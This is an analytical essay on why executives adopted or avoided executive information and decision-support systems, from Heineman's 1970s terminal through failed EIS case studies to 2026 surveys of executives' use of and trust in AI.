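Rockart and Treacy called decision support "a middle management concept", an idea they credited to Keen. Their reasoning was that a DSS is worth building for decisions that recur, such as a bank trust officer's choice of stocks and bonds for each client, or a product manager's choice of a sales promotion several times a year. These decisions are also well enough defined for a company to delegate them to middle and lower managers. The decisions left to top managers do not recur, and each has to be made before anyone can build a model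 for it.

A second reason comes from Isenberg, who, according to Rockart and DeLong, held that executives seldom choose alone from a fixed list of options. Staff and subordinate managers have usually worked on a major decision for a long time before it reaches an executive, and it is rarely possible to observe anyone making the decision. A system designed for one person making one choice has no obvious place in this process.

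The first reason matters little now, because it depended on the months needed to build a model for each decision, which general-purpose AI does not require. The second reason concerns the organization more than the computer. If twelve people shape a decision, a company must decide whose part the machine will take over before handing it the decision. The company may also lose the agreement those people reach while arguing.

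Rockart and Treacy found that almost all senior executives used formal figures at least monthly, to check on divisions, follow sales and examine long-range plans. Mintzberg had noticed very little use of hard data, but both observations can be right, since someone can read a monthly report in ten minutes and spend the rest of the month talking. This monthly use of figures means that executives were already using the kind of information a computer could supply, only on paper and weeks late. Rockart and Treacy did not share Dearden's conclusion that top managers had little use for computers.

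The 20 companies are a poor guide to how often executive systems worked, because the researchers looked for firms that had emphasized information for managers for several years, and the companies now considered most of their systems successful. The researchers wrote that in most large corporations, thirty years of computing had made very little difference at the top, and that attempts to introduce it there had often ended in "unused systems and dust-ridden terminals".

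They listed five features that their successful systems shared, including a separate database for managers, specialists on hand to help, and users who took part in the design. They called all five necessary, but they had no failed systems for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the failures had the same features.

### Ben Heineman's terminal

Rockart and Treacy found a president and chief executive who worked with a computer, Ben Heineman of Northwest Industries, a holding company with nine major divisions. His case alone can refute the claim that no chief executive will work with one.

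Heineman had made his name in railroads. According to *Farley Northwest Industries Inc*, he became president of the loss-making Chicago and North Western in 1956 and insisted on strict timetables. In ten years he turned a $5 million deficit into a $26 million operating profit. He created Northwest Industries in 1967 and expanded the business beyond railroads.

In 1976 Heineman decided he needed a system to help him plan, make projections and follow the divisions' progress. The trade journalist Couldwell later called the idea of a senior executive using a computer at that time "a Buck Rogers-type fantasy". Heineman wanted the system because he believed in "not being the captive of any particular source of information", and because he wanted to analyze the business himself without spending time collecting and copying figures.

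In January 1977 Heineman and five other top executives got access to an experimental system. It offered more than 70 ready-made reports and a few simple calculations, such as compound growth, differences from budget and projected trends. By February he had reached the limits of what it could analyze and was asking for more.

The company then gave him EXPRESS, a computer language for building models and running statistical analyses. By the time of the study, the database behind it had grown to hold 350 financial and operating figures for each operating company, with actual, budgeted, forecast and planned results for every month of the past eight years. It also held 45 series of economic data and key ratios, and the company subscribed to outside databases.

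Heineman wrote his own programs, typed with all ten fingers, and had terminals at home and on vacation. He thought it was often better to do an analysis himself than to hand it to staff, because he knew the business, and he liked being able to try out an idea at once. The computer specialists at headquarters rarely wrote reports. They worked as "coaches" who trained managers, found data and suggested methods, and they built only the large models themselves. Almost all the managers and executives in the corporate office came to use the system.

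Heineman presumably faced the same meetings and interruptions that kept other presidents away from these systems, but he still made time to program. His case also fits the power argument, because the system freed him from depending on what his divisions chose to tell him. But running a holding company largely means comparing subsidiaries by their results, which is easier to do from figures than running a hospital is. Heineman also enjoyed the work, and a company can't make its executives enjoy it. Rockart and Treacy describe how much he used the system but give no evidence that it led to better decisions at Northwest.

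Heineman kept every decision for himself, so his enthusiasm is evidence only about systems that support decisions. He disliked depending on any one source of information, so he might have resisted a system that set the divisions' budgets.

The president of a large bank, which Rockart and Treacy did not name, went through a milder version of the same progression. His terminal showed ready-made reports on branches and loans when he pressed a few buttons, and he could learn to use it in minutes. After a while he wanted to do quick analyses of his own, not just check on the state of the bank. Rockart and Treacy warned that a terminal that only displays reports can soon become an embarrassment if the figures change slowly, because paper works just as well. Some executives may have stopped using their systems for that reason once they had learned what was on the screen.

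### Three uses, and some foot-dragging

Five years later Rockart and DeLong reported on a larger group of more than 25 corporations. They spent slightly less than a day at each, on average, interviewing executives, their staff and technical people. The companies again had a system, and the researchers relied mostly on users' opinions of whether it worked. They found that executives used the systems for three purposes.

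The first use was office work, mainly electronic mail. The chief executive of a midwestern insurance company used it daily and estimated that his system had made him 10 to 15% more productive. Some executives drafted their own memos or kept reminders and contact lists on the computer. These uses were spreading because vendors promoted them and setting them up took little of a manager's time.

The second category, planning and control, was by far the largest among the systems that executives considered successful. A vice president at an aerospace company had been getting program costs that were 30 days old and that subordinates had "heavily massaged." The new system took the figures directly from the cost records and delivered them in two days. At an electronics company, the president and the group vice presidents agreed to receive the same monthly reports. They had argued in meetings about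 who had the right numbers, and could now discuss the future of the divisions instead.

The third was improving the executive's mental model of the business. Only one executive, a physicist who ran a high-technology firm, had built a system mainly for this. He put his views of the company, its industries and the US economy into computer models, and revised his thinking when he saw how the data behaved. Others got the same benefit as a side effect. The chairman of a large manufacturer ran economic models to check the company's sales forecasts, then challenged his subordinates' assumptions.

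In the control systems, the people who resisted were usually below the executive. The general manager of another aerospace organization demanded daily data on every change in the status of its programs, with a written explanation. He eventually got them "despite obvious foot-dragging on the part of many subordinates". As Markus's political explanation predicts, the manager who gained information pushed for the system, and the subordinates whose work it exposed resisted it.

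However, Rockart and DeLong don't say why the subordinates delayed. They may simply have been busy, since explaining every change in writing every day is a lot of work on top of their other duties. AI that drafted the explanations from project records would remove that burden. If the subordinates still delayed, fear of exposure would be the more likely reason, and that is a lasting barrier. The vice president who got costs straight from the records avoided figures that subordinates had massaged, but people can also learn to massage what they enter in the records.

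According to *Information flows amongst executives* (1995), a study from University College Cork in Ireland, senior managers tended to resist systems meant for their personal use. Their main criticism was that specialists imposed technical solutions without properly analyzing the problem. The study mapped how 16 executives in four organizations obtained and exchanged information. The mix of information and communication varied with the activity, the executive's role, and the level of the person the executive was communicating with.

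A sample of sixteen is too small to show which mix goes with which role. But if the mix varies this much even within a small group, a standard set of screens would suit few executives for long. A system that adapts to its user could correct this design fault.

### Getting a subordinate to work the machine

Heineman was unusual in doing his own programming. More often, managers had staff use the system for them, which could be a polite way of rejecting the computer or just ordinary delegation.

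The best clue to why managers avoided these systems comes from companies where the same managers sometimes worked through staff and sometimes did not. EDP Analyzer's *Tools for Building an EIS* (1979) describes Hughes Aircraft, where employees sent more than 6,000 queries a week to the company's databases. Most managers worked through intermediaries, partly because some of the terminals were hard for occasional users to operate. When the information was especially sensitive, they used the terminals themselves, and some had simpler ones in their own offices. These managers were willing to use the machine when they had a reason not to involve an assistant, so they had been avoiding the work of operating it rather than the machine itself.

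Clumsy equipment explains only part of the resistance. Crandall, who sold software to companies in the 1970s, remembers the keyboard as a barrier for executives over 50. But EDP Analyzer reports that many managers at the First National Bank of Chicago used their system through intermediaries, even though it had a light pen and color charts and took about an hour to learn. Some managers, up to the level of vice president, operated it themselves, particularly to analyze the credit of customers asking for major loans. Since learning the system took so little time, those who used intermediaries probably thought that working a terminal was somebody else's job.

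Before the bank built the system, staff members preparing an analysis for a decision spent 86% of their time collecting data, 10% analyzing it and 4% formatting the results, according to the bank's own figures. A manager who sat down at the terminal in those days would have taken on mostly clerical work, so it made sense to leave it to lower-paid staff.

Rockart and Treacy describe a large database that IBM's business plans staff wanted to help answer difficult strategic questions from the chairman and president. It combined records of customers' equipment with an annual survey of IBM's marketing staff and purchased data on other companies. The chairman could rely on its contents without using a computer. Rockart and Treacy expected many senior executives to use computers only in this indirect way, and told companies that they did not need to put a terminal on the president's desk.

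Heineman understood that relying on staff has drawbacks. An assistant chooses what to look up and what to leave out, and may soften bad news. The president of a machinery manufacturer told Rockart and Treacy that he was using his staff too much to rework and graph data that came directly from the computer. He wanted himself or his staff to be able to query the system directly, and did not seem to mind which.

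Some managers really do reject information systems. In *Executive Use of Information Technology*, Marett, Mason and Boonthanom (2001) cite Rockart's description of a "null approach", in which an executive relies on conversations with trusted advisers and needs no information system. They proposed interviewing chief executives and the people who report to them, in several industries, about how they actually used technology. They thought chief executives might get better advice because their managers used the systems. A researcher who studied only the executive could not distinguish this from the null approach without tracing the advice back to the person who prepared it.

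Conversational AI removes most of the work of operating the system, so it should attract managers whose only objection was to the terminal. Others may still send a planner to ask the AI, because a planner can also argue with the answer, find out what the sales director thinks of it, and be present when the president has to defend it.

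## Case studies of executive systems that failed or lasted

The researchers who interviewed executives in the early 1980s mostly visited companies whose systems worked. In the 1990s, others began to study systems that had disappointed their owners, often by questioning executives, developers and middle managers in the same company. Questioning all three groups helps to show who wanted a system and who stood to lose from it.

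### Systems that executives had not asked for

Fitzgerald, in *Executive information systems without executives*, studied four large organizations in food processing, finance and the state sector. On average, they had started their executive information systems just under two years earlier. He interviewed 21 developers and users of the systems. Of the systems' 57 users, 18 (32%) were executives and 39 (68%) were middle managers.

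Fitzgerald concluded, as others had, that executives are not the main users of executive information systems. But companies have far fewer executives than middle managers, so this does not show that executives were less willing to use the systems. Suppose the washing-machine company has 10 executives and 200 middle managers, and five of the executives and ten of the middle managers use its system, which is close to Fitzgerald's average. Executives make up only a third of the users, but half of the executives use the system, compared with one in twenty middle managers.

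The executives' own opinions are better evidence. About 70% of those Fitzgerald interviewed did not think the systems were useful for their work. Their average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (little benefit) to 5 (major benefit), and nobody gave a 5. Several senior executives strongly supported their company's project but admitted they would not use the resulting system.

*Introducing Executive Information Systems into Organizations* (Fitzgerald and Murphy, 1994) reports that 15 of 21 interviewees cited the arrival of suitable technology as a reason for the system, and ten cited pressure from the company's own computing department. Many computing departments had little say in strategy and saw an executive system as a way to win back influence at the top, a motive Fitzgerald and Murphy called "EIS envy". They found little support for other writers' usual explanation, that demand came from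 executives who had become comfortable with computers and had to act faster because of competition. Only one interviewee cited executives' readiness to use computers, and four cited competition.

Some of the most senior executives let the projects go ahead because they feared that competitors would gain an advantage from such systems. Less senior executives did so because they feared falling behind colleagues who had access. Having a system eased these fears whether or not the executives used it, so they gave the projects little of their time.

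Developers therefore had to guess what executives wanted to know. In three of the four organizations, the computing department had started the project but could not easily get access to executives, so it worked with middle managers instead. In two organizations, the head of the project decided what the system should contain. In another, the developers copied the paper reports that executives already received.

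The result was mostly past financial figures, with little from outside the company except daily share prices. One executive called his company's system a "ragbag of information". Fitzgerald compared using a system this way to arriving after a battle to count the wounded. He also described a vicious circle in which executives would not spend time on a system until it was useful, but it needed their time to become useful.

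Most of this problem came from the technology of the time. A developer in the early 1990s had to know an executive's questions in advance, because someone had to build a screen for each kind of answer. An executive with a conversational AI system can ask a question when it comes up. The company must still have the information, but nobody has to get an appointment with the executive a year earlier to find out what to collect.

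One of the four organizations escaped the circle by accident. It had recently been privatized, and its executives wanted to redesign how the company worked, but they could not get other managers to spend time examining their own procedures. The executives backed an information system because building one would force those managers to do so. They cared little whether the project produced a working system. The developers attended board meetings and tracked how executives used the system, so they learned what executives actually did. This organization had ten of the study's 18 executive users, and its executives rated their system higher than executives at the other three organizations rated theirs.

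Fitzgerald thought that many more executives would have used the systems if they had supported strategy, with more information about markets and the outside world. McClemens (2000), in *Executive Information Systems, Company Libraries and the Future of Information Services*, reports on interviews in 1994 with nearly 70 people, most of them at 20 large British companies. At one company, the developers built a prototype that included exchange rates and other figures from the news agency Reuters, updated daily. The final system left them out because there was so little interest. Exchange rates are a small part of what Fitzgerald had in mind, but outside information was evidently not enough by itself.

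### Systems that top executives wanted but did not get

*Organizational Resistance to EIS Development* (Poon and Wagner, 1999) describes failures in Hong Kong that had a different origin. Two companies abandoned their systems after a prototype, although a top executive at each had asked for the system.

The first case was a shipping company whose staff had grown fifteenfold in ten years. Its executive director wanted a system to monitor the business more effectively and examine the details wherever something looked wrong. But the line managers who had always supplied the directors' information would not help the developers define the data. They feared that they would matter less once directors could get figures from a computer, and that their operations would become too visible. They also saw no benefit to themselves, since they would not be using the system.

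The company had also underestimated the cost and had too few developers. Six months after the prototype appeared, the project manager reported that adequate data was hard to get. The director had seen no benefit by then and was reluctant to spend more time explaining what the system should do. The project manager moved to a more urgent project, and the director stopped the work.

At the second company, a utility with over a million customers, the managing director wanted a system for about 15 senior executives. They thought too much information was circulating and hoped the system would reduce it. A committee met regularly for several months to define what it should show. The managing director then found he was too busy to oversee the project and handed the planning to other executives, who cared less about it. The developers had trouble getting time with the executives, who were often vague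 about what they needed. When the executives tried full prototypes, they said the system did not meet their needs, and some found it too complicated to operate.

Poon and Wagner describe both the shipping company and the utility as cases of resistance. At the shipping company, the resistance came from below, as Markus's theory of power would predict. The description is less convincing for the utility, where executives tried a system and found that it did not help them.

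The third company, a railway, had a system that succeeded. Its 17 users included the chairman and the heads of the divisions. The staff who had supplied the executives' information also resisted at first. The company put their names prominently on the screens that showed their data, and let them update the figures and add comments and interpretations. A manager whose name and explanation the chairman sees may gain influence from the system. The railway also trained its executives and their support staff, and demonstrated the system to executives in their own offices.

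Poon and Wagner partly attribute the difference to what they call the Chinese management system, which they found in the two companies that failed. They say the owner in this system makes the important decisions, controls people through personal relationships and often bypasses formal information systems, so information becomes a "currency of power and influence". But three companies are too few to test this, and the railway also had far more money, its own skilled developers and the patience to wait a few years for the first phase.

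Managers guarded information in Britain as well. In McClemens's study, the developers of five systems reported trouble getting people to accept the systems. One developer said of the company's business units, "They guard their own information." At another company, the hostility came mainly from managers at the level below the directors. They said they already had everything in a monthly book. In four of the five cases, the trouble was mostly company politics and reluctance to release information. In the fifth, it was executives' lack of enthusiasm for the technology, which had apparently ended by the time of the interviews. Some of the hostility over information continued after the systems were running.

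We would expect this if awkward technology is a contingent barrier and control of information is a lasting one, though five systems are too few to establish it. Only one of the developers called the resistance significant. McClemens also cites a 1989 American study by Watson and Glover, which found that executives' own resistance to technology was the fourth most common cause of failure, at 28%.

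The shipping managers would still have a motive to resist better technology, but they might not be able to resist it in the same way. They could stall the project because the developers needed them to explain what the data meant and where to find it. An AI system with access to the company's records, reports and correspondence could work out much of this without them. Managers who feared exposure would then have to try to limit the system's access, or be careful about what they wrote down. The railway's solution did not depend on the technology, so a company introducing AI could copy it.

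### Systems that lasted

The best-known success is the MIDS system at the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia. Houdeshel and Watson (1987), in *The Management Information and Decision Support (MIDS) System at Lockheed-Georgia*, reported that it had supported senior executives for eight years. The company's president used it to watch charity contributions as a sign of morale. It ran on standard hardware with software the company wrote itself.

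Houdeshel and Watson judged the system by its benefits, how often people used it and how satisfied they were, which is better than counting log-ins alone. The benefits included better information, better communication and lower costs. Another was a growing understanding of what information the executives required, so the developers did not have to get everything right at the start. Houdeshel and Watson entered the paper in a competition, which gave them a reason to present the system favorably. Still, eight years of use suggests that people needed the system.

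Lockheed-Georgia's executives began using their system around 1979, a little after Ben Heineman began using his at Northwest Industries. The systems studied by Fitzgerald and by Poon and Wagner came more than a decade later, when developers could offer graphics and a mouse. If poor technology had been the main barrier, the later systems should have done better. Researchers did not choose these companies at random, so we can't infer from them how often systems of either period succeeded. But the cases do show that 1979 technology was good enough for some executives, and that having much better technology did not ensure that later executives would accept a system.

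Success might also be temporary. In *The rise and fall of an executive information system* (1997), McBride followed one company's system for nine years. A researcher who studied it only in the good years would have reported a success. Arnott (2008) reports in *Success Factors for Data Warehouse and Business Intelligence Systems* that McBride found the system's success depended on many changing circumstances, including the company's culture and structure, the business environment, internal politics and how strongly the company needed the system.

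Other systems lasted because they gained new users. Wheeler, Chang and Thomas (1993), in *Moving from An Executive Information System to Everyone's Information System*, describe one that failed as a system for top management but became strikingly successful in 1991 as one for all managers and administrative staff. McClemens found a milder version of this in Britain, where most of the systems were successful and spread down the hierarchy but fell short of the original expectations.

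A system that moves down the organization in this way may still inform executives' decisions through their staff. It may even do so better than before, because the people who prepare the president's briefing now have the figures. None of these studies traced the figures far enough to show whether this happens.

Even when senior managers used the systems, it was often for purposes other than making decisions. Thirteen of the managers McClemens interviewed used them to confirm information they had received elsewhere. One doubted some personnel figures and checked them against a system that almost certainly took its figures from the same personnel database. Twelve admitted they sometimes browsed out of curiosity.

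The cases with enough detail to compare are these:

| Case | Who wanted the system | Who stood to lose | What it contained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald's privatized organization | Top managers, as a way to redesign the company | Managers who had to examine their own procedures | Information based on how managers actually worked | Ten executive users and the highest ratings |
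| Fitzgerald's other three organizations | Mostly computing departments | No obvious group | Mostly past financial results | Eight executive users between them |
| Hong Kong shipping company | The executive director | Line managers | Too little data to be useful | Abandoned after a prototype |
| Hong Kong utility | The managing director | No obvious group | Information that did not meet executives' needs | Abandoned after a prototype |
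| Hong Kong railway | Top executives | Staff who supplied information | Data with the suppliers' names and comments | In use by the chairman and division heads |
| Lockheed-Georgia | A senior executive | Unclear | Company information, including signs of morale | In use after eight years |

In both Hong Kong failures, the top executive needed other people's data or time and did not get it. The systems at the shipping company and the utility failed even though each had a powerful supporter. The railway's system lasted even though some people lost out because of it.

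### Explaining success afterwards

Much of the research on executive systems tried to list critical success factors, the few conditions a project must get right. Houdeshel and Watson credited Lockheed-Georgia's success to a committed senior sponsor, carefully defined requirements, a team approach, gradual development and careful choice of hardware and software. Such lists may explain why a system succeeded, or may only describe a successful project in hindsight.

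*Critical success factors revisited* (Poon and Wagner, 2001) applied a list of ten factors to six organizations. Three managed all the factors well and two managed all of them badly. The sixth had mixed results, and its system was neither a clear success nor a clear failure.

The pattern may be too neat to be strong support for the list. If the ten factors were independent and each had an even chance of going well, only about one company in 500 would get the same result on all ten. Poon and Wagner found this in five of the six companies. They suspected that a few deeper factors were behind the rest, and suggested a champion, sufficient resources and a link to the organization's objectives.

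Hindsight could produce the same pattern. People whose project has died may remember a half-hearted sponsor and muddled requirements. Had it succeeded, they might have remembered the same sponsor as trusting the team and the same requirements as flexible. The 1999 cases show how easily this can happen. The railway and the shipping company both wrote their own software. Poon and Wagner allow that this may not have been the cheapest or fastest choice for the railway, but credit the company with "stamina". At the shipping company, they treat the same choice as part of a failure to understand the costs. The companies did differ in resources, but because both built in-house, that decision doesn't explain why their outcomes differed.

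Researchers have not agreed on which factors make information systems succeed. In *Factors, frameworks and theory*, Irvine and Hall reviewed 56 papers on developing these systems for organizations, published between 1979 and 2012. They counted 488 different success factors, with an average of twelve per paper. The most common, user involvement, appeared in only 18 papers, and no paper included all of the top five. Some of the 488 may be different names for the same thing, and the projects were of many kinds, but a company that wanted to follow this research would still have to choose which paper's list to use.

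Several researchers who wrote detailed case studies criticized the success-factor approach as a whole. In *Executive Information System Failure*, Bussen and Myers (1997) compared a failed system at a large New Zealand organization with the published success factors. They concluded that the social, cultural, political and economic setting mattered more than the factors, and that the project team could not directly control much of that setting.

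Nandhakumar made a related criticism in *Design for success?* (1996), after an in-depth study of a large manufacturing company. According to Arnott's summary, the factors affected one another and changed in importance during the project. Nandhakumar also objected, in *Executive Information System Development* (1996), that researchers tended to report successes and attribute them to rational planning. Rockart and Treacy had likewise drawn the five features they called necessary from successes alone.

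The best evidence on the other side is the meta-analysis *Information System Success*, which combines 612 findings from 121 studies published between 1980 and 2004. It shows that characteristics of the users and their surroundings, including support from top management, are related to success across many kinds of information system. The evidence for these factors therefore extends beyond a few famous cases. But top managers may support a system because it already works, so the correlation doesn't establish that their support leads to success.

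Arnott tried to rescue the idea of success factors by tracking them through a project. He studied an Australian insurance company whose chief finance officer wanted a data warehouse, a single store of data from the company's 13 main computer systems, with software for analyzing it. The finance officer's first aim was to improve financial reporting, budgeting and forecasting. Arnott interviewed the people involved and sat in on meetings during the project, so he did not have to rely on their memories years later.

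He scored the project on ten factors, and at first it got four "yes", four "partly" and two "no". The finance officer was an enthusiastic sponsor with money to spend, but outside contractors held all the data, and the plan had grown from one project into six. Then the company hired its first general manager of IT, who had other priorities and a low opinion of the consultants' work. He also made them use Prince2, a method for managing large projects. One consultant compared it to a sledgehammer, and the finance officer complained of reading a document about a document about a process.

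The scores fell to two "yes", three "partly" and five "no". The company canceled the project after spending close to $1 million, when a first version may have been only a month or two from delivery. The finance officer then took over a smaller budgeting and forecasting system, without the IT department. That system succeeded, and Arnott gave it "yes" on all ten scores.

Arnott thought this showed that success factors are useful if researchers also consider the company's circumstances and how they change. But by his own count, the breakdown in relations between the new manager, the consultants and others affected seven of the ten factors, which suggests that the ten scores mostly reflect one event. He also gave the second stage a "no" for resources partly because of a delay that followed the cancellation, so that score is partly a result of the failure it is supposed to explain.

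The lists are better as descriptions than as explanations. Poon and Wagner's list includes "management of resistance", but that phrase does not explain why the shipping company's system failed. It failed because line managers withheld their help, which left the system short of data, so the director saw no benefit and gave up. Someone could have predicted at least the first step before the project began by asking whose help it needed and what those people stood to lose. To test a list of factors fairly, one person would have to score the factors before the outcome was known, and another would have to judge the outcome later.

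General-purpose AI would make many of the listed factors matter less. An executive who can get an analysis by asking for it does not need a development team, defined requirements or a committee to control the project. The Australian finance officer got what he wanted once he had a small system, a main source of data inside the company and no need for the IT department's help. But a chief executive who wants AI to examine the whole company still needs every division's data, and would have to get it from people like the shipping company's line managers.

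## Surveys of how much executives use computers and AI

Early estimates of executives' computer use vary widely. Rae put the share of executives who used a computer directly at 1% in 1986. Rockart and DeLong put it at 10% in 1988, and Paller and Laska reported in 1990 that over 20% had a computer on their desk.

Some of this increase was probably real, because computers became cheaper and easier to use in those years. But the last figure counts computers rather than users, and an executive can have a computer without using it. An estimate also depends on who counts as an executive. Suppose the washing-machine company has a president, nine vice presidents and 40 department heads, and one vice president and ten department heads use a computer. The share of users is 10% among the president and vice presidents, but 22% if we include the department heads.

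Survey results also depend on which companies are sampled. *Executive Information Systems*, a survey of British organizations from late 1994, took most of its sample from the customer lists of two vendors. All 25 organizations in the results had an EIS, yet board-level executives used it in fewer than a third of them. Middle managers used it in about 40%, and specialists such as planners used it in another 40%. A survey that included organizations without an EIS would have found executive use in an even smaller share.

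Most people who did use these systems liked them. About 85% said they were better prepared to make decisions, and only two respondents found their system hard to use. But only six of 27 used their system as their main source for planning or decisions. Many of the others still relied on paper reports or other computer systems.

Most of the older surveys measured only how executives used a system, not whether they trusted it or let it make decisions. An executive can look at a system every day without trusting it, or trust its figures but still make every decision without delegating.

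### Predicting who will use a system

The technology acceptance model, a standard tool in this research, predicts use from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how strongly people believe that a system would improve their performance, and perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe that using it would take little effort. These beliefs shape people's attitude to using the system, which affects whether they use it. Ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because people discover more of what an easy system can do. In the basic model, other factors such as age and training affect use by changing the two beliefs.

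The model implies that replacing the keyboard with a touchscreen will help only a little if the president of the washing-machine company thinks a sales screen would show nothing new.

According to Pijpers (2001), in *IT-gebruik door topmanagers*, researchers first developed the model in the early 1980s for IBM, which wanted more people to accept its products. The model suits a computer manufacturer, which can make its products more useful or easier to use. Beliefs about usefulness and ease of use therefore mostly describe contingent barriers.

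El-Kordy's *Understanding the Utilisation of Executive Information Systems* (2000) tested an extended version of the model on 216 EIS users in the UK. The strongest predictor of use was the pressure people feel from others whose opinions matter to them (the "subjective norm"), which the basic model leaves out. Usefulness came second and ease of use fifth. Together, the five predictors explained 47% of the variation in use, and the rest came from measurement error or factors outside the model.

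Pijpers got a different result for social pressure. He sent a long questionnaire to about 90 top managers, mostly in Western Europe, at 21 multinationals that used the same brand of EIS. He tested 27 factors that might affect their beliefs, attitudes or use, and social pressure was not among the nine that mattered. This may be because, as he wrote of top managers in general, companies often choose them for their vision and strong personality, and the people around them seldom make them use a computer.

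The two studies may disagree because their respondents differed. El-Kordy surveyed users of executive systems, and Fitzgerald's cases suggest that many such users were middle managers, who have more reason to care what their superiors think. If so, a president who uses a system can get subordinates to use it, but there may be nobody who can get the president to start.

Most of the nine factors that mattered in Pijpers's study were personal. Younger managers found the EIS easier to use and more useful than older managers did. Managers who enjoyed using it, or who were confident that they could learn to do complex things with a computer, also had a higher opinion of it. Support from the organization directly increased use. Access mattered too, since some managers had opinions about the EIS but no way to log in to it.

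One of his results does not fit the model well. Managers with longer experience had a more positive attitude to information technology but used it less. They may have had better networks of people to ask, or more staff to operate the system for them.

Pijpers also found that the difficulty and variety of a manager's tasks had no effect. The job itself could still keep top managers away from computers. The study compared top managers only with one another, so it could not detect anything about the job that discourages all of them equally.

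Pijpers's and El-Kordy's studies also contain almost no information about executives who reject a system. Only 2.3% of Pijpers's respondents, about two people, did not use the EIS at all, and most used it to analyze data or run their own queries. El-Kordy's sample consisted entirely of users. The studies can still help explain why some people use a system more than others. Pijpers based his article on his doctoral thesis, *Senior executives' use of information technology*.

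These surveys also rely on self-reports collected only once. A manager who has just called a system useful may feel inconsistent admitting that they rarely open it. In the model, people use a system because they find it easy, but they may find it easy because they have used it for years. To separate the two, researchers would have to survey people before and after the system arrives, and preferably check their answers against the system's log.

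### Executives go online

By the end of the 1990s, most senior executives at large companies were using computers. IndustryWeek reported on an Andersen Consulting survey of more than 1,700 chief executives, finance chiefs and heads of information technology from 1,000 of the world's largest companies and 22 countries. Of those surveyed, 71% used the internet at least once a week. The survey dates from 2000 at the latest, because Andersen Consulting changed its name to Accenture at the start of 2001.

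Only 36% of the executives said they felt comfortable using the internet, so at least 35% must have been using it every week without feeling comfortable. This fits El-Kordy's finding that usefulness and social pressure matter more than ease of use.

The survey is weak evidence about presidents because the sample included heads of information technology, who could hardly avoid the internet. It is also weak evidence about whether executives used the internet to make business decisions, since they could have been reading the news or their email. US executives used it most often to follow their own investments. But the survey does show that large numbers of senior people were willing to use a computer themselves, which many writers in the 1980s had doubted.

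### An hour and a half a week

The best recent figures on executives' own use of AI come from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. The economist Nicholas Bloom is one of the 13 authors. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey asked whether respondents personally used AI in a typical working week, and offered four answers:

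| Personal use of AI | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour a week | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours a week | 24% |
| More than 5 hours a week | 7% |

The average was about 1.5 hours, with little difference between countries. Chief executives used AI more often than finance chiefs and other senior managers did.

These figures deserve more weight than most because of how the researchers found their respondents. Central banks ran the surveys in three of the countries, and a university ran the Australian one. In the United States and the United Kingdom, recruiters telephoned executives to confirm their identities and did not pay them to take part. Yotzov and colleagues cite research suggesting that impostors can make up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives.

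The samples were also meant to represent businesses in general. German firms with only one employee were eligible, so not all of these executives are comparable to the president of a multinational. The other recent surveys mostly cover larger companies.

US executives averaged 1.7 hours of AI use a week and US employees 1.8, though Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, treated the survey results as a sign of a gap between bosses and workers. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same firms. The true difference may be slightly larger, because the researchers asked employees about generative AI and executives about AI technologies more broadly. Even so, the gap is much smaller than in the 1980s, when clerks worked at terminals all day and most company presidents never touched one.

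In the British part of the survey, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% around the end of the year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Senior managers' responsibilities hardly changed in those months, while the technology improved and became more familiar. Comparing the two periods therefore comes close to separating contingent barriers from durable ones, and it suggests that much of the non-use remaining in early 2025 was contingent.

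As the technology improved, the pressure on executives to use it also changed. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) covers 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, half of whom believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right. BCG sells advice on AI and may benefit from that anxiety, but if the figure is roughly correct, some executives probably started using AI because they were afraid not to. Pijpers found no effect of social pressure on top managers in 2001, but he was studying an internal reporting system, and no board would have dismissed them for ignoring it.

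The survey of hours also misses executives' use of AI through their staff, because it covers only personal use. Yotzov and colleagues note that senior executives can tell their subordinates to use AI. About 69% of the firms surveyed used AI in some form, but the results do not show how much of its output reached senior executives.

BCG's survey suggests that chief executives spend more time learning about AI than using it. Of the three groups BCG sorted them into by commitment to AI, even the least committed reported spending five hours a week expanding their expertise, and the most committed reported eight or more. These hours include discussions, briefings and demonstrations as well as trying out the tools. Respondents to the Yotzov survey reported using AI for an hour and a half a week, but many of them worked at smaller companies than BCG's respondents, so the two figures aren't directly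 comparable.

Hours are also a poor measure of influence. Ten minutes an executive spends asking AI whether to buy a competitor could matter far more to the company than four hours a week spent having it tidy up emails. And as AI systems improve, executives may need less time to get the same answer.

By contrast, Futurism reports that 62% of the 200 business leaders in another British survey, conducted by the market research agency 3Gem, said they used AI to make most of their decisions. Solis, in *AI Is Changing More Than Work, It's Rewiring Executive Decision-Making*, dates the report to March 2026 and attributes the survey to Confluent, a software vendor.

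The larger survey is the safer guide to how much executives use AI, because it has 12 times as many British respondents per month and a better method of finding them. Its British executives averaged 1.4 hours of AI use a week, and a quarter never used it. An executive who involves AI in most decisions within that time must make few decisions or spend very little time asking about each one. Both surveys could be right, but the smaller one may have reached unusually keen users, or its respondents may have counted any decision for which AI had summarized a document.

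### Trusting AI over one's own judgment

In an August 2026 survey by the research and media company Charter, 32.8% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of individual contributors, employees who do not manage anyone (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). The survey covered 5,002 US office workers at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 503 were executives, a group that included vice presidents, owners and founders as well as top officers.

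Managers below the executive level gave almost the same answer as the executives, at 34.8%. The sample included only 503 executives, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The clear difference is between people who manage others and people who do not.

The figure seems hard to reconcile with executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week. One reason is that Charter surveyed only people who already used AI at work, while Yotzov and colleagues included those who never did. If 28 out of 100 executives never use AI and a third of the other 72 trust it over their own judgment, that makes about 24 in 100, which is still a large share but less than a third. The surveys were also at least six months apart, and both AI and executives' habits were changing quickly.

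People can trust something without spending much time with it. A person may look at a map for one minute a day and trust it completely. An executive who trusts AI may spend less time on it than a doubtful colleague who checks each answer twice.

Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, offered two explanations for why executives trust AI more than other workers do. The first is that executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and AI helps them look smart. The second is that AI is good at summaries but less good at the specific problems that individual contributors face.

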